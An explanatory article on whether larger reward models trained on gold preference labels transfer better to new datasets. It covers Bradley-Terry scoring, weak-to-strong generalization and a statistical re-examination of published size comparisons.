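# Do larger reward models transfer better? Gold-label training, distribution shift and the strong ceiling

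## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score meant to track how good people would find the response. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Without a reward model, human raters would have to score each answer.

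Human raters can judge answers to only a sample of what people ask chatbots, so developers train a reward model on one collection of rated answers and then rely on its scores for other kinds of prompts and answers. A reward model transfers well if it still picks out the better answer in these new cases. Larger reward models are usually expected to transfer better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and that larger ones usually generalise better. This expectation also matters outside chatbot training, because researchers who study how to oversee AI measure their methods against a large reward model trained on trusted labels.

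### From comparisons to scores

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. So the training data for reward models mostly consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, the response a rater preferred, and the response the rater rejected. The standard design, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in code, adds a small layer to a language model already trained on a large body of text. This layer turns the model's final internal state into one number.

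To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose each response has a hidden strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, and the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

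where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A, a step-by-step method, scores 2.0, and response B, advice to buy a new shirt, scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference matters. In training, the penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater preferred. The penalty here is 0.20 if the rater preferred A and 1.70 if the rater preferred B. The gradient on the two scores is also about four and a half times as large if the rater preferred B.

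The formula doesn't require human values to be a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever the raters rewarded on the data they saw. This can cause problems with transfer. If the raters favoured careful answers, and the careful answers in that dataset were also the long ones, a model that scores length can do nearly as well in training as one that scores care.

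Researchers grade a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response labelled better. Guessing gives 50%, so a model at 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The measure ignores margins, so a pair ordered correctly by 0.01 points counts as much as one ordered correctly by 5. Accuracy near 100% is rare on everyday helpfulness data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter models on each of three helpfulness datasets and found accuracies between 71% and 79% on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

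### What makes a label gold

Gold labels are the trusted preference labels supplied with a dataset, as opposed to labels from a weaker model. Despite the name, preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

A gold label depends partly on the policy of the people who build the dataset, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes that policy in detail. NVIDIA had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded pairs where those three were more than two points apart, and averaged and rounded the three ratings for each remaining pair. Raters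 of computer code were told to check whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and raters of non-English answers were told to mark down responses in the wrong language. These rules are sensible, but NVIDIA chose them, and a rater elsewhere may not consider code comments at all.

Other datasets replace human raters with an AI model. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 score four responses to each prompt side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They argue that an AI judge costs less and is easier to scale. Wang and colleagues object that such labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which agreed with the labels of a standard reward-model benchmark only 86% of the time. They also object that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers.

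Cui and colleagues provide some evidence on how far the AI judge and human raters agree. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model only on GPT-4's scores and tested it on four datasets with human labels. The model matched the human label on 65% to 68% of pairs, more than the open reward models of the day, and they took this as a sign of strong generalisation. We can't tell from the accuracy figure how many of the mismatches, about a third of pairs, were the model's mistakes and how many came from GPT-4 disagreeing with the raters. A reward model that had learned GPT-4's policy perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever the humans had chosen otherwise. "Gold" therefore means only that a label is faithful to its own dataset's labelling policy.

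### What shifts between datasets

The dataset that a reward model learns from is its source dataset, and a different dataset used to test it is a target dataset. A test on held-out pairs from the source is in-distribution; a test on data from a different distribution is out-of-distribution. Between a source and a target, any of these may change:

- the prompts, in topic, length or difficulty;
- the responses, in style and in which models or people wrote them;
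- the annotators;
- the rule for what counts as better.

Even datasets that share a purpose can differ greatly. Le and colleagues found that prompts averaged 565 tokens (word fragments) in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, a set of human choices between two assistant replies. Preferred responses averaged 389 tokens in the NVIDIA dataset and 56 in Anthropic's. Annotators can also differ within a dataset. NVIDIA hired one firm for its English and coding pairs and another for its multilingual pairs. Raters from the first firm mostly judged one response clearly better, while raters from the second tended to judge the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their raters differently, but they also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

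LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data-labelling company Scale AI made an early attempt to separate some of these factors in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took a small reward model trained to rate English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. New responses therefore lowered accuracy about three times as much as new prompts, at least for one small model and one rather artificial kind of shift. Because translation leaves the human labels unchanged, the experiment doesn't test transfer to new annotators or a new rule.

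Most tests of transfer instead use two existing datasets, so everything on the list changes at once. Le and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments and do not try to separate the effects. When accuracy falls on a target dataset, the reward model may have learned something that is useless outside the source dataset. The target's raters may also have wanted something different, in which case part of the drop does not reflect a flaw in the model.

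### What counts as worse transfer

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as model size rises. The best-known collection of cases is in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). It comes from a public contest that received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse. In one task, the prompt asks for a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models are more likely to finish the quotation as they memorised it. The paper proposes four causes: models repeat memorised text, imitate bad patterns in the training data, follow worked examples that are correct but misleading, or solve an easy "distractor" task inside the real one instead. The last cause seems the most relevant to reward models.

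Such trends can reverse as models get larger. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested a model of 540 billion parameters, about twice the previous maximum, on the eleven contest tasks. On six of them, accuracy fell with size and then recovered. But *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of up to 10 billion parameters still beat models of 70 billion or more on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%). The small models averaged 66% on those problems and the large ones 42%, though part of that gap comes from selection, because the study chose the problems on which small models did better.

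These studies had language models answer questions or continue text. For reward models under distribution shift, the corresponding claim is that a larger model trained on gold labels from a source has lower preference accuracy on the target than a smaller model trained on the same source. People easily confuse this with two weaker claims: that the larger model is less accurate on the target than on the source, and that its accuracy drops more than the smaller model's.

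A larger reward model can lose more accuracy than a smaller one on new data and still score higher, as one case from Le and colleagues shows. They trained two open models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on gold labels from RAIL, a dataset about responsible AI behaviour. They then tested both on Anthropic Harmless, a set of human choices of the less harmful reply. The 8B model fell from 92.0% to 69.6%, and the 1.7B model fell from 89.3% to 67.8%. The larger model's drop was slightly bigger (22.4 points against 21.6), but it had started 2.7 points ahead and finished 1.8 points ahead, so it is still the better choice for the new data.

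Drops in accuracy are also a poor guide to transfer because they depend on how hard the target dataset is. A Llama model with one billion parameters, trained on Anthropic Harmless, scored 70.0% on that dataset and 90.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels separate safer from less safe responses. The score was probably higher on PKU-SafeRLHF because its pairs are easier to tell apart. Comparing two models on the same target removes this problem, and it is the comparison that matters for whether size helps transfer.

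### The weak-to-strong experiment

Much of the interest in large gold-trained reward models comes from an OpenAI experiment described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). RLHF works when people can tell good behaviour from bad. A future system might write a million lines of intricate code that no person can check, and human feedback on it would be unreliable. Nobody could yet test this problem directly, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the more capable future system.

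The procedure trains three models. A small model learns from gold labels and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels fresh examples, mistakes included, and a larger model learns from those labels alone; this is the strong student. Finally, another copy of the larger model learns directly from gold labels. That copy is the strong ceiling, and its accuracy is supposed to show what the larger model can do under ideal supervision. The headline measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

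$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of 20 points, so PGR is 50%. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0. The formula relies on the ceiling being well above the weak supervisor, which may not be true once the test data shift.

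Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its teacher because a large pretrained model already represents many tasks well internally, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. They acknowledge two differences between this setup and humans supervising superhuman models. Future models may be very good at predicting what humans would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy small models' errors. Today's models were also trained on a great deal of human-level work on the tasks in question, while no such record exists for superhuman work. Both differences would make the results look too optimistic.

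The results varied a lot by task. On 22 language-understanding datasets, a GPT-4-sized student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst for reward modelling on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

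Burns and colleagues raised PGR by 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without any preference labels. This extra training also improved the gold-trained model, so they had to retrain the ceiling before they could compute a fair PGR. A strong ceiling therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on its size.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) extended the experiment to shifted data. In this test at Anthropic, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on NVIDIA's preference data, and the test set also drew on two outside benchmarks. The ceiling was a model trained on the source data and tested partly out-of-distribution. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%, while a team of AI agents reached 97% in five days.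 When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

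## How often does a larger gold-trained reward model transfer worse than a smaller one?

Weak-to-strong experiments train both the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling on gold labels, so testing the two on other datasets shows whether the larger one transfers better, even if the researchers set out to study something else. Le and colleagues published the most direct comparison in May 2026. Across 24 transfers from one dataset to another, the larger model was more accurate in 22, tied in one and was less accurate in one, by about one percentage point, which is within sampling error.

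### How the comparison works

Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3-Preference and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category. They used no examples from those two datasets for training or tuning. They removed pairs whose two responses had equal scores, since neither response is better.

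The models come from two open families, Llama (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion). Le and colleagues call the smaller model in each family the "weak teacher" and the larger one the "strong ceiling", but both learned from gold labels on the source dataset. With two families and six source datasets, there are 12 pairs of a small and a large model. Each pair is compared once in distribution and twice out of distribution, which gives 12 in-distribution and 24 out-of-distribution comparisons.

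Le and colleagues fine-tuned all the models from existing chat models using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. They gave the thin matrices a rank of 16, so *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. They trained every model for three passes through its data at a learning rate of 0.0002 and evaluated it after the third pass.

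### The larger model wins almost everywhere

The table shows preference accuracy, in percent, for all 24 transfers. The gain is the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller model's.

| Trained on → tested on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gain | Qwen 1.7B | Qwen 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 60.98 | +8.02 | 59.43 | 58.40 | **−1.03** |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 63.89 | 73.50 | +9.61 | 67.42 | 71.88 | +4.46 |
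| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 64.26 | 67.76 | +3.50 | 61.64 | 65.36 | +3.72 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 65.51 | 71.47 | +5.96 | 68.58 | 75.23 | +6.65 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 64.48 | 71.26 | +6.78 | 67.21 | 69.73 | +2.52 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 62.14 | 64.67 | +2.53 | 62.09 | 62.99 | +0.90 |
| Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.75 | 92.64 | +1.89 | 87.97 | 93.21 | +5.24 |
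| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 88.49 | 90.24 | +1.75 | 82.73 | 87.46 | +4.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 61.58 | 64.88 | +3.30 | 63.58 | 64.53 | +0.95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 76.98 | 81.19 | +4.21 | 81.50 | 81.50 | **0.00** |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 68.62 | 70.23 | +1.61 | 67.75 | 69.58 | +1.83 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.62 | 96.48 | +2.86 | 91.24 | 95.34 | +4.10 |

The accuracies are from Le and colleagues. The gains, counts and averages are calculated from their full accuracy table. The larger model's mean gain is 3.6 points out of distribution (median 3.4) and 2.2 points in distribution, although in distribution the larger model is more accurate in all 12 comparisons. Size therefore seems to help more on new datasets than on the familiar one. Differences in difficulty between the test sets can't explain this, because each of the six has the same weight in both averages.

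The larger models also drop less from familiar to new data. On average, the small models fall from 78.0% to 71.4% and the large ones from 80.2% to 75.0%. The Qwen models trained on RAIL and tested on Anthropic Harmless are one exception.

Llama gains 6.1 points on average across the helpfulness transfers, while the other three combinations of family and category each average between 2.6 and 2.9. Without Llama's helpfulness results, the overall mean falls to 2.8 points.

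The target matters too. The average gain is 6.7 points when the target is UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, but 2.6 points on Anthropic Helpful and 1.9 on Anthropic Harmless, whose labels come from people. One possible reason is noise in the human labels. Suppose a share η of the labels in a test set is wrong at random. A model that is truly right with probability *a* will then match the label with probability

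$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta$$

and any real difference between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a true gain of 4 points would look like 2. Nobody knows the share of wrong labels in the Anthropic datasets, but even the 8B models trained on them reached only 71% to 73% on their held-out pairs, so it could be substantial.

How many of the 22 wins could be luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for answering this. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is

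$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the standard error of the difference between two separately measured accuracies is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. By this test, 12 of the 22 wins are significant at the usual 5% level. The other ten are too small to establish one by one, partly because some of the test sets are small. HelpSteer3 has only 915 test pairs, so a gain there has to exceed about 4 points.

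The wins are much more convincing together than individually. If model size made no difference, the larger model would lose about half the time. The 24 transfers aren't independent, since each trained model appears in two of them. Averaging those two transfers for each source and family leaves 12 comparisons, and the larger model wins all of them, which would happen by chance about once in 4,096 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 12 comparisons share six test sets and start from only four chat models.

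### Is the one reversal real?

The case in which the larger model transferred worse involved Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. Of the 2,332 test pairs, the 1.7B model judged 1,386 correctly (59.43%) and the 8B model 1,362 (58.40%), a difference of 24 pairs.

Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.0 point. If we treat them as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the loss of 1.03 points is well under that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

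However, the two models judged the same pairs, so treating their results as separate measurements wastes information. Pairs that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Miller therefore recommends analysing the differences question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, better-designed comparisons can detect differences several times smaller.

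A question-by-question test requires the number of pairs on which the models disagreed, which Le and colleagues don't report. If the models disagree on *D* pairs, the standard error of the net difference is about √*D* pairs. The reversal is a net loss of 24 pairs, which would be significant at the 5% level only if *D* were below 150, or about 6% of the test set. That seems very unlikely for two models that each get about 40% of the pairs wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 1,130 pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses in a worked example, they would disagree on about 565, and the loss would be almost exactly one standard error.

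This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of test pairs. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a second run of the same recipe can give a different accuracy. Le and colleagues say they averaged over three random seeds (the numbers that fix these random choices), and they report a standard deviation for each accuracy. These deviations are hard to trust because real deviations from three runs would vary much more. Among the 72 results for gold-trained models, 0.72 appears 17 times and 0.77 appears ten times, in unrelated cells, and no value is higher than 0.77.

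Most of the 72 gold-trained accuracies probably come from one run each, not an average of three. Of the 72, 71 match a whole number of correct answers out of 2,332 pairs, as a single run always would, but an average of three runs would do so only about a third of the time. If most are single runs, we can't tell how much the reversal would change if the training were repeated.

The reversal is also the worst of 24 results, and the worst result in any set tends to look worse than it is. Several of Qwen's gains are close to zero, so we should expect some losses by chance. If the larger Qwen model had no true advantage on just two of its 12 transfers, it would have about a three in four chance of losing at least one of them.

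Still, there is some evidence that the gold-trained 8B model's low score on Anthropic Helpful was not just an unlucky run. Le and colleagues trained further versions of Qwen 8B on HelpSteer3, using labels from the 1.7B model in place of gold labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the ordinary version scored 59.4%, level with the 1.7B model. A version with an added term that rewards confident predictions scored 57.9%, one that stopped training early scored 56.3%, and one with a LoRA rank of 8 scored 55.7%. If the gold-trained 8B model had only been unlucky, one would expect some of these versions to score clearly above the 1.7B model. But all of them are compared with the same 1.7B score, so a lucky run of the small model could also explain the pattern. Another version, trained on labels that the 8B model had helped to produce by writing out its reasons, scored 67.6%, so the larger model can do better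 on this target.

On the same transfer, the larger Llama model scored 8 points higher than the smaller one. The effect of size therefore differs by 9 points between the families, which is more than four standard errors and almost certainly not sampling luck. Much of that difference comes from the small models. Llama 1B scored 53.0%, barely better than guessing, while Qwen 1.7B scored 59.4%, and the two 8B models are only 2.6 points apart. The Qwen result is weak evidence that size did harm. The most reasonable reading is that moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful is hard for both families, and that Qwen's extra size brought little or no benefit there.

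One loss in 24 is also a rough estimate of how often such losses happen. Even if the transfers were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 21%. Some of the small measured wins could also be true losses. On Anthropic Helpful, a true loss of one point would be measured as a win about a quarter of the time, using the larger of the two standard errors.

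### Did both models see the same gold examples?

A fair test of size would train both models on the same data. Le and colleagues split each source's training set into two halves. The small model learned from the gold labels in the first half, then relabelled the second half for the student. They don't state which gold labels the larger model learned from. It may have had the same half as the small model, the other half, or the full training set.

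The first two options would make little difference, since the halves are random samples of the same size. The third would give the larger model twice as many examples (7,862 pairs against 3,931 for RAIL, the smallest dataset), so some of its advantage would come from the data. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) avoids the problem by setting aside 4,000 gold-labelled examples per dataset for training both the base models and the strong ceiling.

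The Qwen results weakly suggest that the amount of training data could matter. In distribution, the larger Qwen model gains 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 and 2.7 on RAIL, the two smallest training sets, but less than one point on each of the other four. Doubling the data usually helps most when there is little of it, so this is roughly what one would see if the larger model had the full training set. But larger models may also make better use of a small training set, and the Llama results don't follow the same pattern, since Llama's smallest in-distribution gain is on RAIL.

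If the larger model had more data, the 22 wins would be weaker evidence about the effect of size. The one reversal would be slightly more surprising, because the larger model would have lost despite having more data.

### What else differs besides size

Meta built the two Llama models differently. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the company made the small model by pruning (cutting parts out of a larger network), then restored its performance by training it to match the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Training on outputs from the 8B model it is compared with here might narrow the gap between them, and damage from pruning might widen it. The size ratio also differs between the two families. The larger Llama is about six and a half times the size of the small one, which has 1.23 billion parameters, while the larger Qwen is less than five times the size of the smaller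 one. Some of Llama's bigger average gain may reflect this larger difference in size.

All four models had also been trained as chat assistants before Le and colleagues began. Meta trained the small Llama through several rounds of alignment, including direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers. A reward model built on it therefore starts with some information about what people prefer that didn't come from the source dataset. If this earlier training left the 8B models better at judging answers, they would transfer better whatever they learned from the gold labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from models that had only been pretrained. The comparison is still relevant for a developer who would start from a chat model anyway, but it can't separate the effect of a better starting point from the effect of size on learning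 from the gold labels.

Using the same settings for both sizes may have favoured one. The best learning rate often depends on model size, and a larger model may start to memorise its training pairs sooner. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained for a single pass to limit this, compared with three passes here. Le and colleagues show that the length of training can matter as much as size, at least for 8B models trained on a weak supervisor's labels. When such models learned from HelpSteer3, stopping early raised Llama's accuracy by 2.3 points on Anthropic Helpful and 1.5 points on UltraFeedback, but lowered Qwen's by 3.1 and 0.8 points. Changes this large could create or remove a one-point reversal. A stricter comparison would tune each model separately on held-out source data and compare the best versions.

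Several things change at once between datasets, so we also can't tell from the results which kind of shift a larger model handles better. For example, Qwen's extra size might help with unfamiliar prompts but hurt with a new labelling rule, and the two effects could cancel out on Anthropic Helpful.

The biggest gap is in the range of sizes. Each family has only two models, so we can't tell whether accuracy rises steadily between them or would keep rising beyond 8 billion parameters. The table would be the same if a family's transfer peaked at 8 billion and got worse at 70 billion.

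## Do wider studies find that accuracy on new data rises with size?

Other studies also find that larger reward models usually score higher on new data, including at sizes well above 8 billion parameters. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It trained models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same three preference datasets. In 54 comparisons on outside tests, the larger model was more accurate in 45, tied in two and was less accurate in seven, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Some published rankings put small reward models above large ones, but the models in those rankings also differ in training data and base model, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of size.

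### Comparisons within one model family

All the models in this comparison come from the Qwen2.5 family. The training sets were HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 human comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs) and RLHFlow (an open collection of about 800,000 pairs). The team trained each model for at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out source pairs. Choosing versions this way makes the comparison fairer than training every model for a fixed three passes, as Le and colleagues did.

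The 18 tests fall into four groups. Objective tests pair a correct answer to a maths, coding or knowledge question with an incorrect one. Adversarial tests pair a good response with a deliberately flawed one. Subjective tests use the preferences of people or an AI judge, and safety tests cover harmful requests and requests that only look harmful. The table shows the 72B model's average gain over the 7B model, in percentage points, calculated from the team's full results.

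| Type of test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +2.4 | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| Adversarial (3) | +3.5 | +4.2 | +3.6 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.9 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Safety (4) | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| All 18 | +2.2 | +2.9 | +3.4 |

Size helped most on objective tests, where there is a right answer. The gain on these tests was greater with larger training sets, perhaps because the larger model makes better use of extra data, but the three datasets also differ in content. The gain on subjective tests was small, which may be partly due to noisy labels. One of the three tests also had little room for improvement, since both models scored above 97% on it.

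Five of the seven losses were on safety tests. On the harmlessness part of RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, the 72B model did worse whichever of the three datasets it was trained on, by 3.3, 0.2 and 2.4 points. These three results are not independent because they share test pairs, but they look more like a pattern than the single reversal in Le and colleagues' 24 transfers does.

All these accuracies include a correction for style. For each test set, the team estimated how strongly response length, lists, headers and bold text predicted the label, and combined that estimate with the reward model's score. The correction probably favours the larger model, judging by a second experiment in the same paper.

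That experiment used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The team paired answers to the same question, treated the one with more net upvotes as better, and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs. Each pair appeared only once in training, so the models had little chance to memorise them. The team then measured the training penalty on test sets from other sources. This penalty depends on how far apart a model's scores for the two answers are, so it can change differently from accuracy.

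On objective tests, size determined whether the training helped. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of the six test sets with more votes. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including one of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved throughout. On adversarial tests, all three sizes improved steadily with more data.

On subjective tests, more data did not lower the penalty at any size, and the 7B and 72B models performed about equally well. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Their larger models relied less on length and formatting, while the crowd raters and GPT-4 seemed to favour both. With the style correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B on the human-labelled sets but was still slightly worse on the set labelled by GPT-4. A larger reward model can therefore do worse on a target dataset because it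 shares less of the raters' bias, which counts as worse transfer only if one wants the model to have that bias.

A study of AI-generated videos found a similar result. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, trained three sizes of InternVL3 vision-language model to judge the videos. The training videos came from the developers' own collection, and the new videos came from other generators, such as Google's Veo 3. Human annotators had marked each video as a pass or a fail. The table shows accuracy in percent.

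| Task | Test videos | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic physics and bodies | Familiar | 76.25 | 78.48 | 78.57 |
| Realistic physics and bodies | New generators | 77.65 | 81.43 | 81.71 |
| Match to the prompt | Familiar | 77.48 | 79.02 | 78.83 |
| Match to the prompt | New generators | 58.45 | 63.46 | 65.29 |

As in Le and colleagues' results, size helped more on new data than on familiar data. Going from 1B to 8B added 3.8 points on realism and 5.0 on matching the prompt for videos from new generators, against 2.2 and 1.5 for familiar videos. Lian and colleagues describe the step from 8B to 14B as one of diminishing returns, but it is less than one doubling, while 1B to 8B is three. Per doubling, the gain on realism fell from about 1.3 points to 0.3, while the gain on matching the prompt rose from 1.7 to 2.3. Only the realism results clearly show diminishing returns.

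The 14B model did have a smaller average margin between passing and failing videos from new generators. The margin fell from 5.51 to 5.19 on realism and from 0.92 to 0.71 on matching the prompt, though both are still well above the 1B model's. Lian and colleagues suggest that the 14B model may have overfitted. Margins can matter even when accuracy barely changes. In a separate test, the team added a term to the training objective that cut the margin by a fifth but left accuracy almost the same, and a video generator trained against the resulting reward model was worse.

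The differences between 8B and 14B may also be too small to rely on. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same 8B model, with identical in-distribution accuracies, scores 80.08% and 60.25% on the new generators. These scores are 1.4 and 3.2 points lower than in the size comparison, so something other than size can change the results by more than going from 8B to 14B did.

The third series uses generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words. The models described so far are scalar, meaning that they output one number for each response. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained generative models that read two answers and first classify the question. For a maths or coding question, the model solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its solution. For other questions, it writes a set of criteria and applies them. In both cases, it then names the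 better answer.

Chen and colleagues tested models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Average accuracy was 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% for those trained from Qwen2.5 chat models, and 69.2%, 79.6% and 81.5% for those trained from versions that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. In both series, accuracy rose on all three benchmarks with each increase in size. The team also chose learning rates by size, which Le and colleagues did not. However, the training data covered chat, safety, maths and code, as the benchmarks do, so the shift between training and testing was probably milder than in many transfers between datasets.

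### Why small models can beat large ones on a leaderboard

Chen and colleagues contrast their results with two series of scalar reward models, InternLM2 (7 and 20 billion parameters) and Skywork-Reward (8 and 27 billion), in which they say the smaller model does better. These are the clearest published claims that scalar reward models don't benefit from size, but neither is strong evidence.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
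|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.8 |
| Skywork 8B (Llama 3.1) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| Skywork 27B (Gemma 2) | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |

The larger InternLM2 model scores higher than the 7B model on two of the three benchmarks and lower on RMB. Chen and colleagues report its average as 73.6, but its three scores average 73.8, only 0.1 points below the 7B model's average. The two Skywork models differ by 3.5 points, but the 8B model is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 27B model on Google's Gemma 2, so the gap could reflect a difference between Llama and Gemma.

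Both large models lose most on RMB, where the 72B Qwen model also had trouble with harmlessness. But larger models do not generally do worse on RMB, because Chen and colleagues' own models improved on it with each increase in size.

Differences in training data can outweigh differences in size. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites and tested each version on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 71.7% for Stack Exchange, 62.8% for Quora and 62.3% for Reddit. Stack Exchange's lead of about 9 points is roughly three times the average gain from making the model ten times larger. Models from different developers usually differ in their training data, so a smaller model could often score higher even if size helped in every case.

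Selection adds to the problem, because Chen and colleagues listed only the best-performing existing models in each category. A small model needs some other advantage, such as better data, to make such a list, while a large model can qualify partly through size. Size will therefore seem to matter less among the listed models than it does among reward models in general.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides a more extreme comparison. Its benchmark tests whether a reward model favors the response that suits a particular user. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Other prompts then each described a situation in which one of the four was the right choice. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the four responses, ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly.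 Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, reached 70.0%. On the harder task of picking the best of the four, where guessing gives 25%, Qwen3 scored 49.3% and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 49.2%.

The larger model wasn't trained as a reward model, whereas Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on a large, carefully filtered set of preference pairs. The comparison suggests that such training can make up for a thirtyfold difference in size. It doesn't show how well a 235B model would do with the same training.

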